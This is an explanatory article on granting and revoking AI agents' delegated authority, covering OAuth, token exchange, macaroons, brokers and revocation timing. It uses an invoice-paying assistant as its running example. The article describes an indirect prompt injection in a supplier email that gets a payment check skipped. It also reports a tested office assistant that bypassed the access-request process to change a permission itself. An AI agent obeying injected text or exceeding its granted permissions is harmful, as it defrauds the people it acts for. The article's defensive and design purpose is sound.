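# Revoking an AI agent's delegated authority and limiting what injected instructions can make it do

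## How an AI agent comes to act with a user's authority

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step towards a goal and ordinary software carries out that step. Agents answer email, file expense claims, change code and pay bills. For almost all of this, a person or an organisation must lend the agent authority, because the mailbox and the money belong to them. Security engineers have been lending authority to software for decades under the name of identity and access management, and the field has established standards and well-documented mistakes.

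Agents create two problems for those standards. First, a user may want to withdraw an agent's authority partway through a task, and doing so is harder than it sounds. Second, agents read a lot of text written by strangers and sometimes follow instructions in it, and nobody can yet guarantee a limit on what such text can make them do.

### Authentication, authorization and delegation

*Authentication* establishes who is making a request, for example by checking a password or a cryptographic key. *Authorization* determines what that party may do. A bank clerk who signs in correctly may still have no right to approve a loan. *Delegation* means letting someone else use part of one's own authority. The person who delegates keeps that authority and usually remains responsible for how it is used. Security engineers use the word *principal* for any person, organisation or program that can hold authority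 and be held responsible for its use.

It is easy to set up authentication and neglect to decide what an agent may do. *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece in Biometric Update, describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. There was no attacker, and nobody had told it to do this. The author points out that a sign-in shows who is asking and a request shows what that person wants, but neither settles what the agent may do about it.

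### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a finance manager at a manufacturing company has an AI assistant that pays suppliers. The assistant reads the inbox where suppliers send their invoices, asks a second agent to check the bank details on each invoice against the company's records, and queues the payments. The second agent is a *sub-agent*, an agent that is given part of another agent's task and authority.

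Before any of this the assistant needs permission to use the company's payment service. The usual way to give it is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user open part of an online account to a program without telling the program her password. It goes like this:

1. The assistant sends the manager's browser to the *authorization server*, the system that issues access tokens and can revoke them. The request names the *scope* that the assistant wants, which is a list of operations and the resources they apply to. Here it is creating payments from one company account.
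2. The manager signs in at the authorization server, so the assistant never handles her password. A screen shows her the scope and she agrees to it. The authorization server stores a *grant*, the record that she has delegated stated authority to this agent under stated conditions.
3. The authorization server sends the browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code. The assistant trades the code, together with proof of its own identity, for an *access token*, a credential that it can present to a service to show that it has a grant. Often it gets a *refresh token* as well.
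4. The assistant calls the payment service and attaches the access token. The service checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired, that the authorization server issued it for this service, and that the scope covers the payment. If so, the service creates the payment.
5. Access tokens commonly last minutes or hours. When this one runs out, the assistant presents the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new one. The manager does not have to be at her desk for this, and she may not know that it happens.

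The inbox takes a similar permission of its own.

After step 2 the manager has no part in the process. The payment service deals with a token, and most tokens are *bearer* tokens, which work for whoever presents them. In *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo warn that a bearer token carries no proof that its holder is the rightful one. In August 2025 attackers stole OAuth tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent connected to its customers' Salesforce databases, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations, according to Kovalsky of the security vendor Netskope in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*.

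Engineers can tie a token to a cryptographic key so that someone who steals only the token cannot use it. This is worth doing, but it does not help when the rightful holder makes the unwanted request, as in both problems above.

### Acting as the user or on her behalf

The five steps give the assistant an identity separate from the manager's, but many deployments skip them. People give an agent their own password, or run it on a laptop under their own account. The agent then *impersonates* them, meaning that the services it calls have no way to distinguish its actions from theirs. Fisher and Galluzzo say in the NIST post that credential sharing has quickly become a common way to connect agents. Some teams instead let the agent use a powerful shared account, which has enough access to get a demonstration working. Afterwards, the log shows only that the shared account took an action, and nobody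 can establish who wanted the action or who approved it.

The alternative is to give the agent its own identity and have it act on the user's behalf with a token that names both of them. OAuth supports this through an extension called token exchange. The usual argument for this approach is accountability, but it also makes authority easier to revoke. If the assistant has been using the manager's password, the obvious way to cut it off is to change the password, which may also disconnect her phone and anything else that relied on it. With a separate grant, she can end the assistant's access without disconnecting anything else.

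Companies can impose this on agents they run themselves. An online shop has little control over how a customer's agent identifies itself, and if the customer has shared her password with the agent, the shop may mistake it for her. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, is working on agent credentials that would link back to a user, but Fisher and Galluzzo describe that work as in its early phases.

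The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives an agent a standard way to find and use outside tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent find another, hand it a task and get the result back. In the invoice case, the assistant might reach the payment service through MCP and the sub-agent through A2A. The sub-agent also needs a credential. If the assistant forwards its own token, the sub-agent gains the power to make payments, even though its only job is to compare account numbers. A careful designer would have the assistant pass on a credential with fewer permissions, a practice known as attenuation.

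### Why correct authentication solves neither problem

Suppose the assistant has its own identity, the manager has read and agreed to the scope, and no one has stolen anything. At 9:40 the assistant gets a new access token that is valid for an hour. By 10:00 it has prepared three payments and queued them for the payment service. The manager then withdraws the assistant's authority.

*Revocation* is the withdrawal of a grant or credential before it expires. When the manager revokes the assistant's grant, the authorization server can mark it as revoked immediately and refuse the refresh token from then on. But many services check access tokens by verifying a signature and reading the expiry time, without consulting the authorization server. The payment service works this way, so it will accept the assistant's existing access token until 10:40, and the assistant can still send all three payments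 at 10:05. The sub-agent may also hold a credential with its own expiry time.

Kovalsky describes a similar gap in how organisations monitor access. Systems that recheck running sessions look for human signals, such as a change of location or device. An agent signs in once, then calls one service after another with credentials that stay valid throughout, and nothing it does prompts a new check.

One of the emails in the inbox, apparently from a supplier, contains text that an attacker wrote for the assistant rather than for a human reader. This is *indirect prompt injection*, in which instructions are placed in content that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions to the agent. The email might give a new account number for the supplier and add that automated systems should treat the number as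 already verified. The false account number alone would be ordinary invoice fraud, which the sub-agent's check is meant to catch, but the added sentence is an injected instruction that gets the check skipped.

This can work because a language model receives the manager's request and the supplier's email as one run of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, with varying success, but a model can still fail to do so. A warning in the agent's standing instructions, its *system prompt*, is also text that the model can fail to follow. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, write that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden", according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They see the risk as greatest where one agent can access sensitive data,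 read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, and they advise against letting any one component do all three. Amazon sells security products for this market, though the advice does not depend on buying them. The advice is inconvenient for the manager because her assistant handles bank details, reads email from strangers and sends payment orders. If she removed any of these abilities, she would have to divide the job among several programs.

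Suppose the assistant follows the email's instructions earlier that morning and creates a fourth payment, to the attacker's account. Unlike the other three, which wait in the queue, this payment goes out at 9:50, while the manager's grant is in force. The token is genuine, unexpired and issued for this payment service, and its scope covers creating payments from the paying account, so the service has no grounds to refuse.

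Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a *confused deputy*. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler there had permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one customer, who had no right to write to the billing file, gave that file's name. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there and found that it could, so the compiler overwrote the billing data.

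Hardy's remedy was to make the caller hand over the authority to write to a file along with the file's name, so that the compiler would not need to use its own permission on a customer's behalf. This doesn't carry over to the inbox in an obvious way, because the compiler took a file name from a fixed place in a command, while the assistant has to work out what to pay from prose that anyone with the address can send. If the grant listed the approved bank accounts, it would stop the payment to the attacker, but an email could still get a real supplier paid twice.

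The records would also look normal. In May 2026, six national cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. It includes a confused-deputy scenario in which an agent with excessive privileges acts under a trusted identity. Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a vendor's blog post, quotes the agencies as saying that the resulting audit logs "appear legitimate and delay detection". Giving the assistant its own identity helps an investigator see which agent made a payment, but the token doesn't show whose idea the payment was.

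A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the other. Instant revocation would stop the three payments at 10:00, but not one already sent at 9:50 on an attacker's instructions. An assistant that no email could mislead might still send three payments at 10:05 that the manager no longer wants.

### What NIST asked, and what has followed

NIST publicly raised both the revocation of agents' authority and the risk of injected instructions in February 2026, though it did not give them equal attention. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them, was considering a project on agents. In a short concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public what the project should cover. They proposed to start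 from existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, which already uses OAuth as its main way of authorizing agents.

The paper asks little about revocation. It mentions revocation in a question about managing agents' cryptographic keys, and it suggests that SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems, might be used to revoke agents' identities. But revoking a key or an identity is different from withdrawing a specific permission. The manager at 10:00 wants her assistant to stop paying suppliers; she doesn't want to delete its identity. None of the paper's questions covers how to withdraw one delegation mid-task or what should happen to queued work. The closest asks whether authorization policies can change when an agent's context changes, and its example is an agent that gains tools.

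*Least privilege* is the rule that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Booth and colleagues asked how to apply it to an agent whose necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Even careful configuration doesn't remove this difficulty. The manager could list the accounts that the assistant may pay, but she would struggle to list in advance everything that a disputed invoice might require.

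They asked which controls help prevent direct or indirect prompt injection, and which can minimise the harm once it has happened. The second question presupposes that prevention will sometimes fail. A related proposal was to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that rules about its actions could depend on their origin.

The paper confines the project to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. The project leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, and may cover agents that serve the public or private individuals at a later stage. It also excludes language models that work from training data alone and retrieval-augmented generation systems, in which a model looks up documents to help it answer. The invoice assistant would fall within these limits, but a supplier's own agent that writes to the assistant to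 argue about a late payment would not.

Comments closed on 2 April 2026. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice for the conference talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The August blog post drew on these responses. In September, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on keeping access tokens out of attackers' hands, which are more relevant to thefts like the one at Drift than to the problems in the invoice case.

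On 27 October, Booth (2026), two NIST colleagues and Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own accountable identity, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. What an agent may do should stay separate from what it decides to try. No single principle is enough to stop a confused deputy, which takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions. Biometric Update also reports that NIST concedes current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

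The notice for Galluzzo's talk, on the conference programme for 10 November, still called the NCCoE project "planned". The project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now lists its status as "Soliciting Comments". SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies now have to use for AI. The page summarises the earlier responses and gives no fixed deadline for new ones. NCCoE plans to finish the project with a practice guide that includes working examples from its laboratory. Until then, someone building the invoice assistant can get principles from the project but no tested design to copy.

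## Choosing how much authority to delegate, and in what form

With no tested design to copy, the finance manager's company has to decide for itself what the assistant may do and what kind of credential will carry that permission. A good way to compare the options is to suppose, as Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) do in *Delegation Without Trust*, that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and then ask what the agent could still do. An agent in that state is *fully hijacked*. Both work for VotalAI, which sells an access-control product for agents, but anyone can apply the test without buying it.

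| Form of grant | What a fully hijacked assistant could do | What it takes to withdraw the grant |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own session: the assistant works as if it were her | Anything she can do, including things unrelated to invoices | Ending her session or changing her password, which cuts her off too |
| A broad bearer token: one token for the whole finance system | Anything in the finance system; it could also send the token to an attacker, who could use it from elsewhere | Getting every service to refuse the token, or waiting for it to expire |
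| An on-behalf-of token: it names both the manager and the assistant and covers one service or task | Anything in the narrower scope, plus whatever further tokens the authorization server agrees to issue | Cancelling the token and, separately, any token that the assistant got in exchange for it |
| A short-lived token tied to a key that the assistant's software holds | Anything in scope, from its own machine; the token alone is useless to a thief | Refusing to renew the token and waiting out the minutes that remain |
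| A macaroon or Biscuit: a token that its holder can narrow without asking anyone | Anything its restrictions allow; it could also pass on copies, narrowed or not | Getting the service to refuse the original grant and every token made from it |
| A credential kept by a broker: a separate program that makes calls for the assistant | Anything the broker's rules allow, but only through the broker | Changing the rule at the broker, provided the assistant has no other route |

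A company can combine several of these. For example, Dantuluri and Sundi's broker issues tokens that are narrow, short-lived and tied to a key.

### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines the standard OAuth extension for getting an on-behalf-of token. For example, to have its sub-agent look up a supplier's bank details, the assistant sends the authorization server a *subject token*, which represents the manager, and can add an *actor token*, which represents the sub-agent. The request can also name the target service and the scope needed. The server applies its own policy and returns a new token, which may name both parties. The token's "act" (actor) entry can record a whole chain of agents.

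The standard permits a narrower token but leaves the narrowing to the server's policy. It also allows an impersonation token, which identifies only the manager. A request can be broader than intended, because a client that names several services and several operations is asking for every operation at every service. If the assistant asks for "read" and "write" at both the supplier records and the payment service, it is asking for permission to change the supplier records, even if it only needs to read them.

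Withdrawing authority is also awkward. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the assistant's token does not necessarily cancel the sub-agent's unless the company has built that link itself.

The "act" entry is more useful for investigating an agent than for restraining it. McGuinness, in an essay for security practitioners, calls it an advisory record that doesn't limit what the chain of agents may do. An unreviewed mailing-list note, *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, describes how someone with two genuine tokens could falsify the record by splicing the tokens' histories into a chain that never happened, because no signature protects each step separately. Services also lack a common way to write these entries. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness,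 2026) proposes one, but it is still an individual's draft, not a standard.

Tying a token to a key prevents a thief from using the token without the key. The authorization server records in the token which key the agent's software holds, and the service requires proof of that key with each request. Two OAuth extensions do this, one through the encrypted connection (mutual TLS) and the other through a signed proof attached to each request (DPoP). A hijacked assistant can still get its own software to supply the proof, so the key doesn't reduce what it can do from its own machine. The key also needs protecting. In Dantuluri and Sundi's test, a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's identity.

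A short token lifetime limits the damage regardless of who the attacker is. If the assistant had been using two-minute tokens when the manager withdrew its authority at 10:00, it would have lost the ability to pay suppliers by 10:02 instead of at 10:40.

### How a macaroon narrows authority

Token exchange requires a request to the authorization server every time an agent delegates work. Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid that request. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called *caveats*, and a short code that shows whether anyone has tampered with the list.

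The code comes from a *keyed hash*, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short value. Anyone with the key can compute the value, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the value. H(key, message) denotes this function. In this example, the company keeps its supplier records and payments in one finance system that accepts macaroons.

1. The finance system has a secret key, K, which it never gives out. It creates a grant for the assistant and computes s0 = H(K, "grant 17").
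2. It adds the manager's restriction, "read supplier records, or pay approved suppliers up to $5,000", and computes s1 = H(s0, that restriction). The assistant receives the identifier, the caveat and s1. It never sees s0.
3. The assistant wants the sub-agent to check the bank details of one supplier, Northfield. It adds "read Northfield's bank details only" and computes s2 = H(s1, that caveat). Then it adds "before 9:45" and computes s3 = H(s2, that caveat). It can do this on its own because it already has s1.
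4. The assistant gives the sub-agent the identifier, the three caveats and s3, and keeps s1 and s2 to itself.
5. When the sub-agent makes its request, the finance system starts from K, repeats the whole calculation and compares the result with s3. If the two match, it checks that the request satisfies every caveat on the list.

The sub-agent can add a fourth caveat by using s3 as the next key. To remove "before 9:45", it would have to present s2, which it could get from s3 only by reversing the hash. If it only deletes the caveat from the list, the finance system's calculation no longer produces s3 and the request fails. Adding a generous caveat such as "may pay anyone" doesn't widen the sub-agent's authority, since the request must still satisfy all the earlier ones.

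None of this makes the assistant itself safer, because it still has s1. An attacker who hijacks the assistant can make it use that broader token directly or give it to the sub-agent. A plain macaroon is also a bearer token, so anyone who copies the sub-agent's macaroon can read Northfield's bank details until 9:45.

Any service that can check a macaroon can also create one, because both require the key K. Macaroons therefore suit one finance system better than a group of companies that don't trust each other. Biscuits use public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one. They need more computation, especially for long chains, according to Bucci, Caballero and colleagues in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft that Alan Karp edits for the Decentralized Identity Foundation.

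### Keeping the credential at a broker

Bucci and colleagues doubt that an agent built on a language model can keep a secret from someone who asks for it cleverly enough. They include Karp's proposal to give the agent no secrets. Instead, ordinary software, which he calls an Agent Policy Enforcer, holds the credentials and uses them when the agent asks. In the strictest version, the agent can reach other agents and services only through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests.

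A hijacked assistant would then have no credentials to leak, but the company would have put many credentials in one place, and a break-in there would be worse than the compromise of any one agent. A less strict option is the token vault that Kalyanasundaram describes in *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents*. The vault keeps the refresh token and gives the agent a new access token with narrow permissions when it needs one. The agent can still leak that access token, but not the refresh token needed to renew it.

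Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker and measured how far it confines a compromised agent. They first examined what developers get by default from the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and from MCP's authorization rules. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the MCP specification. None of the three frameworks confined a hijacked agent's tool calls or narrowed authority when one agent delegated to another. None is presented as an authorization system, so this is a gap for developers to fill more than a defect. MCP did better because its rules tie each token to a particular server, but they provide no way to narrow authority at each handover. Dantuluri and Sundi contradict themselves on whether MCP supports revocation, listing partial support in one table and none in another.

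Deployed MCP servers may be less secure than the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, in which more than 40% offered tools with no authentication. Zhou's team also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

For the main experiment, Dantuluri and Sundi generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a pairing of a tool and a resource. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions if it held the main agent's bearer token, but an average of 1.5 under the broker.

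Both numbers follow from the design. The authors set up the bearer token to cover everything. The broker refuses any action outside the sub-agent's token, so 1.5 is just the average number of actions in the sub-tasks they generated. The experiment used no language model, and the authors have not released their code. The experiment does test whether the program enforces the intended rule, but their other checks are equally informative about that. The broker withstood 11 direct attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to answer.

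An advantage of the design is that the sub-agent's access doesn't grow when the company connects more systems. Any design that issues narrow tokens and enforces them at every service would also have this advantage.

### A harmful payment inside the permitted scope

Dantuluri and Sundi report that their broker stops an agent from becoming a confused deputy, but it can do so only when the attacker wants something outside the agent's scope. The broker checks only the token's signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, whether the right agent is presenting it, and whether the action fits its caveats. If the assistant's scope covers creating payments from the company's account without further restrictions, the fraudulent payment at 9:50 passes all four checks.

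A tighter scope would catch this fraud. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, describes an invoice agent much like the manager's. One of its sample rules allows a payment only if the user is an accounts-payable analyst, the amount is at most 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and the risk score is below 70. Under a rule like this, the payment service would refuse to pay the attacker, as long as it checks the account number and not just the supplier's name.

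The assistant must also be unable to edit the list of approved suppliers, because if it can edit the list, it can pay anyone. In the coalition's first example of failure, an invoice agent has broad write access to financial systems, and an attacker gets it to alter supplier records.

Even with all this in place, an email could get Northfield paid twice, or paid $4,900 for goods that never arrived. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. If the company allowed ten payments a day of up to $5,000 each, a hijacked assistant could cost it at most $50,000 a day. But this limit doesn't separate good payments from bad ones. That requires knowing where a payment's details came from, which none of these tokens records.

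### Least privilege when the agent makes the plan

Paying routine invoices is repetitive enough for the manager to write down what it involves. NIST's question about least privilege becomes hard when the work is less predictable. Bucci and colleagues explain that an engineer can work out a conventional program's permissions in advance because its code spells out how it will do its job. But an agent decides how to do the job while doing it, so the smallest sufficient set of permissions changes as it goes.

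Suppose Northfield disputes an invoice. The assistant might start with the purchase order, then find that it needs the delivery note from the warehouse system, and then the contract. McGuinness argues in his essay that a fixed list of permissions will be either too restrictive for such an agent to be useful or too broad to be safe.

One response is to limit the resources an agent can access instead of listing the operations it can perform. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) give the example of an agent that may edit proposals but not budgets. They work at Huawei and are arguing for their own framework, in which an agent's access builds on the rules that already apply to its user. For the disputed invoice, the manager could let the assistant read anything filed under Northfield but nothing under payroll. Limiting resources works well for reading but less well for payments, because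 restricting the assistant to the right bank account doesn't limit how much money it can send from that account.

Another response is to issue a new scope for each task. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets the assistant ask for permission to pay a stated sum to a stated supplier, whereas an ordinary scope might just allow it to "create payments". If the assistant misbehaves while handling one invoice, it has no authority over the next. But each task needs another request to the authorization server, and somebody has to decide what the task requires before the agent has worked it out. If they allow too little, the agent stops halfway. The description can also go out of date because, as McGuinness notes, the client declares the purpose once, when it makes the request. If the manager cancels an order after the assistant has its token, the token still allows the payment.

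South disagrees with Bucci and colleagues about who should make that decision. South suggests that AI could help turn a plain instruction, such as one to book travel for a conference, into precise permissions that ordinary software then enforces. Bucci and colleagues think a language model probably cannot be what grants permissions during a task. Their position is safer when the permissions depend on untrusted text. If a model reads Northfield's email to decide what permissions the assistant needs, the email can influence the scope of those permissions as well as the payment.

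The remaining option is to start with narrow permissions and widen them when the agent asks. Bucci and colleagues describe how this tends to go for a cautious user. She starts an agent with few permissions and thinks about each request for more. Because she almost always says yes, she begins to click OK without thinking, and eventually she grants broad permissions to stop the interruptions. South argues that speed is also a problem, because an agent managing an advertising budget might make hundreds of changes in seconds, far too many for anyone to review one by one. South instead proposes a policy with set limits, but the white paper concedes that authorizing a flexible agent in advance conflicts with least privilege.

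If the manager does widen the grant, she can at least make the added permission expire when the task ends, so that it doesn't become standing authority. She should also review the whole set of permissions, not just the new one. Bucci, Caballero and Karp warn in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* that an agent can combine several grants to do something that none of them was meant to allow. For example, an assistant that is allowed to read suppliers' bank details and send email can send those details to a stranger.

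### Extending OAuth or building on capabilities

In a white paper, South argues for extending OAuth and the related OpenID standards to AI agents. An agent that calls an outside service is, for these purposes, another client application, and engineers have years of experience giving such applications limited access. Companies already run authorization servers, single sign-on and logs that an agent can use. If every vendor instead invents its own identity system for agents, developers will have to connect to each one separately and defend against different weaknesses in each. South says that the existing standards work well when one organisation controls everything and the user is present, but less well when tasks cross organisations or run for days.

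The Coalition for Secure AI agrees and advises companies to avoid separate systems just for agents. Kalyanasundaram also agrees and would treat any new mechanism as a last resort. Some of these people have a commercial stake in the answer. Kalyanasundaram works for the identity vendor WSO2, and WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to businesses, supported South's time on the white paper.

A *capability* is a credential that itself proves that its holder may do a particular thing, like a key to one door. In their draft, Bucci and colleagues argue that services should require proof that a request is authorized instead of asking who is making it. They take from Marc Stiegler a list of seven things people rely on when they share in ordinary life. People share without delay, share only part of what they have, and pass on what others shared with them. They also combine what they get from different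 people, take back what they gave, hold someone responsible for its use, and do all this across organisations that don't trust each other. Bucci and colleagues say that identity-based systems support this kind of sharing poorly.

The argument for capabilities is stronger for agents. A company gains little from knowing the identity of an agent that existed for eight seconds, because only the person or company that set it to work can bear responsibility. Capabilities also address the cause of Hardy's confused deputy, which, according to Bucci and colleagues, is that naming a resource is separate from having permission to use it. If the assistant held a separate capability for paying each approved supplier, an email could still name the attacker's account, but the assistant would have no capability for paying it. The double payment to Northfield would still go through, however, even with these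 capabilities.

The same document acknowledges that every kind of capability has a weakness, because it depends on a secret that an agent may give away. The document is at an early stage, with a placeholder where the abstract should be.

The two camps overlap on technology. South accepts macaroons and Biscuits for decentralised networks of agents, and Bucci and colleagues include OAuth 2.1 in their list of suitable technologies. One difference is the role of identity. The coalition wants every agent to have its own identity and services to consult that identity when they decide on a request. In a capability system, services decide based on proof of authorization, and identity matters mainly for working out who is responsible afterwards.

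They also disagree about whether to stop agents passing authority on. The coalition tells companies to set a maximum length for chains of delegation. Bucci and colleagues consider such limits a mistake, because an agent that may not delegate can still share its credential or relay another agent's requests as its own, and either way the log shows the wrong agent. They would let agents delegate freely, as long as no agent can pass on more authority than it has. A token tied to a key makes sharing harder but doesn't prevent relaying, so the capability camp has the better argument on this point. A limit on chain length is still somewhat useful for catching a badly designed agent that keeps creating sub-agents.

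Token exchange is the simpler choice for the manager's company, which runs both agents and has one authorization server. The server can apply the company's rules to every handover and keep a record of it. Macaroons or Biscuits become more attractive if the sub-agent belongs to another firm, or if the assistant must pass on work when it cannot reach the server. But the company then no longer knows which narrower tokens exist, which is a problem when it wants to revoke them.

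## Revoking credentials, including those passed to other agents

When the finance manager clicks "revoke" for the invoice assistant, the authorization server can record her decision almost at once. But the assistant loses access only when the services it calls start refusing its credentials. How long that takes depends on how each service checks credentials and whether the assistant has passed any of its authority to other agents.

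### What a revocation request does

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way for a client, here the assistant's own software, to cancel an OAuth token. The client sends the token and proof of its identity to a revocation address at the authorization server. The server confirms that it issued the token to that client and then cancels it.

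The standard is mainly for cleaning up when a user logs out or uninstalls an application, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say it generally isn't meant as a defence against stolen tokens. It is also a poor defence against a hijacked assistant, because the assistant would have to ask for its own token to be revoked. The manager's click instead goes straight to the authorization server. Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the handling of such requests to whoever runs the server, saying only that users may withdraw grants by other means and that clients must be ready for a token to stop working at any time. The company therefore has to find out what its own server does when she clicks.

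The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. If the client revokes a refresh token, a server that supports both should also cancel every access token from the same grant. If the client revokes an access token, cancelling the refresh token is optional. If the server leaves the refresh token working, the assistant can get a new access token within seconds, so it is safer to revoke the whole grant.

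The server's reply to a revocation request is weak evidence that the request worked. HTTP status 200 means either that the server cancelled the token or that the token was already invalid, so an administrator who pastes in the wrong string also gets a 200. If the server replies with status 503, the client must assume that the token still works and try again later. Even after the server cancels a token, the change may reach some of the company's servers later than others.

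### How the payment service finds out

Nothing so far has reached the payment service. It can get the news in several ways, or simply wait for the token to expire.

Some access tokens are only reference numbers, so the service has to look each one up at the authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) standardises this lookup. The service sends the token, and the server replies with whether it is still active, what it allows, who authorized it and which client received it. If the service does this on every call, the assistant's next payment after the revocation fails. Many services store the reply to save time, and they go on accepting a revoked token until they discard the stored reply.

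Other tokens are self-contained, and a service checks them on its own until they expire, as the manager's payment service does.

A *status list* is a compromise between the two. The issuer publishes a signed list with one entry for each token, and each token contains its position in the list. The service downloads a fresh copy every few minutes and looks up tokens in it. One download covers every agent, but a revocation has no effect at the service until the next download.

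The authorization server can also push notice of a revocation to the service. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Framework* defines how two systems set up a channel for security messages. Its *Continuous Access Evaluation Profile* (CAEP) defines messages about running sessions, such as notice that one has ended. The service can then refuse the affected tokens, even if their signatures are valid and they have not expired.

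The table below compares these methods using invented figures. In this example, the assistant takes 12 actions a minute, and the authorization server does not renew the assistant's token after the revocation.

| How the payment service checks | Longest delay | Actions still possible | Requests to the authorization server in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally, with a 60-minute token | 60 minutes | 720 | 1 renewal |
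| Locally, with a 5-minute token | 5 minutes | 60 | 12 renewals |
| Against a status list downloaded every 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 60 | 12 downloads, however many agents there are, plus renewals |
| Locally, with a pushed signal that arrives in 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 6 | 1 renewal, if the token lasts an hour |
| By asking the authorization server on every call | None, except for a call in progress | The one in progress, if any | 720 lookups |

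These are upper limits. The assistant's token had 40 minutes left when the manager clicked, which would allow 480 actions.

The cap on operations that South suggests also helps when revocation is slow. An agent with a token valid for ten payments can make at most ten before revocation takes effect, however long that takes. But the payments have to be counted, so a cap works better when a single payment service checks the token than when several services check it independently.

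### Revocation times at Microsoft

Microsoft runs a large system based on CAEP that connects its identity service, Entra, to services such as Exchange Online for email and SharePoint Online for files. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Microsoft released a preview in October 2020 and the finished version in January 2022.

Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* gives expected times for different changes to take effect. When an administrator disables an account or a user changes her password, services should respond in near real time, but they can take up to 15 minutes. An agent working at the invented rate of 12 actions a minute could take 180 actions in that time. Changes to group membership or access policy can take up to a day, though Microsoft has cut this to two hours for some policy updates. Only rules about network addresses take effect instantly.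 These are Microsoft's own figures, not independent measurements.

The client must also support early revocation. When a service rejects an unexpired token, it sends back a challenge, which the client must handle by discarding the token and requesting a new one from Entra. Older clients can't process the challenge, so they still get ordinary one-hour tokens. Guest accounts don't get the fast response, and several people editing a document together may keep their access until they close it.

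Coverage has grown one service at a time. Azure DevOps, which stores code and manages software projects, could once take up to an hour to respond to a deleted account, according to Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft (2025) announced in August that the service was starting to act on events pushed to it.

The events are also much broader than the manager's decision. The nearest match on Microsoft's main list is an administrator revoking all of a user's refresh tokens, which would disconnect the manager's other applications too. An agent with its own identity is easier to cut off separately. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that a supported program can lose access to Microsoft Graph, the company's main data interface, within minutes after someone disables or deletes its identity, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. The feature has limits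 on scope and licensing. Disabling the assistant's identity would not affect the manager's account, but it would stop the assistant for everyone else who uses it.

Because Microsoft can push events, it lets tokens in these sessions last up to 28 hours and says this doesn't weaken security. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes aren't necessarily good. If a signal never arrived and nothing else ended the session, an agent taking 12 actions a minute could take up to 20,160 more before its token expired.

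### What faster revocation costs

Checking every call puts a heavy load on the authorization server and makes each payment wait for a lookup. If 1,000 assistants each made one call every five seconds, the server would have to answer 200 lookups a second. With five-minute tokens, it would have to handle only about three renewals a second.

The more serious problem is that the authorization server can fail. If it is down for ten minutes, a payment service that checks every call must either stop taking payments or accept tokens it cannot check. With five-minute tokens, every assistant loses access before the server returns, whereas with 60-minute tokens issued at random times, only about one assistant in six needs a renewal during the outage.

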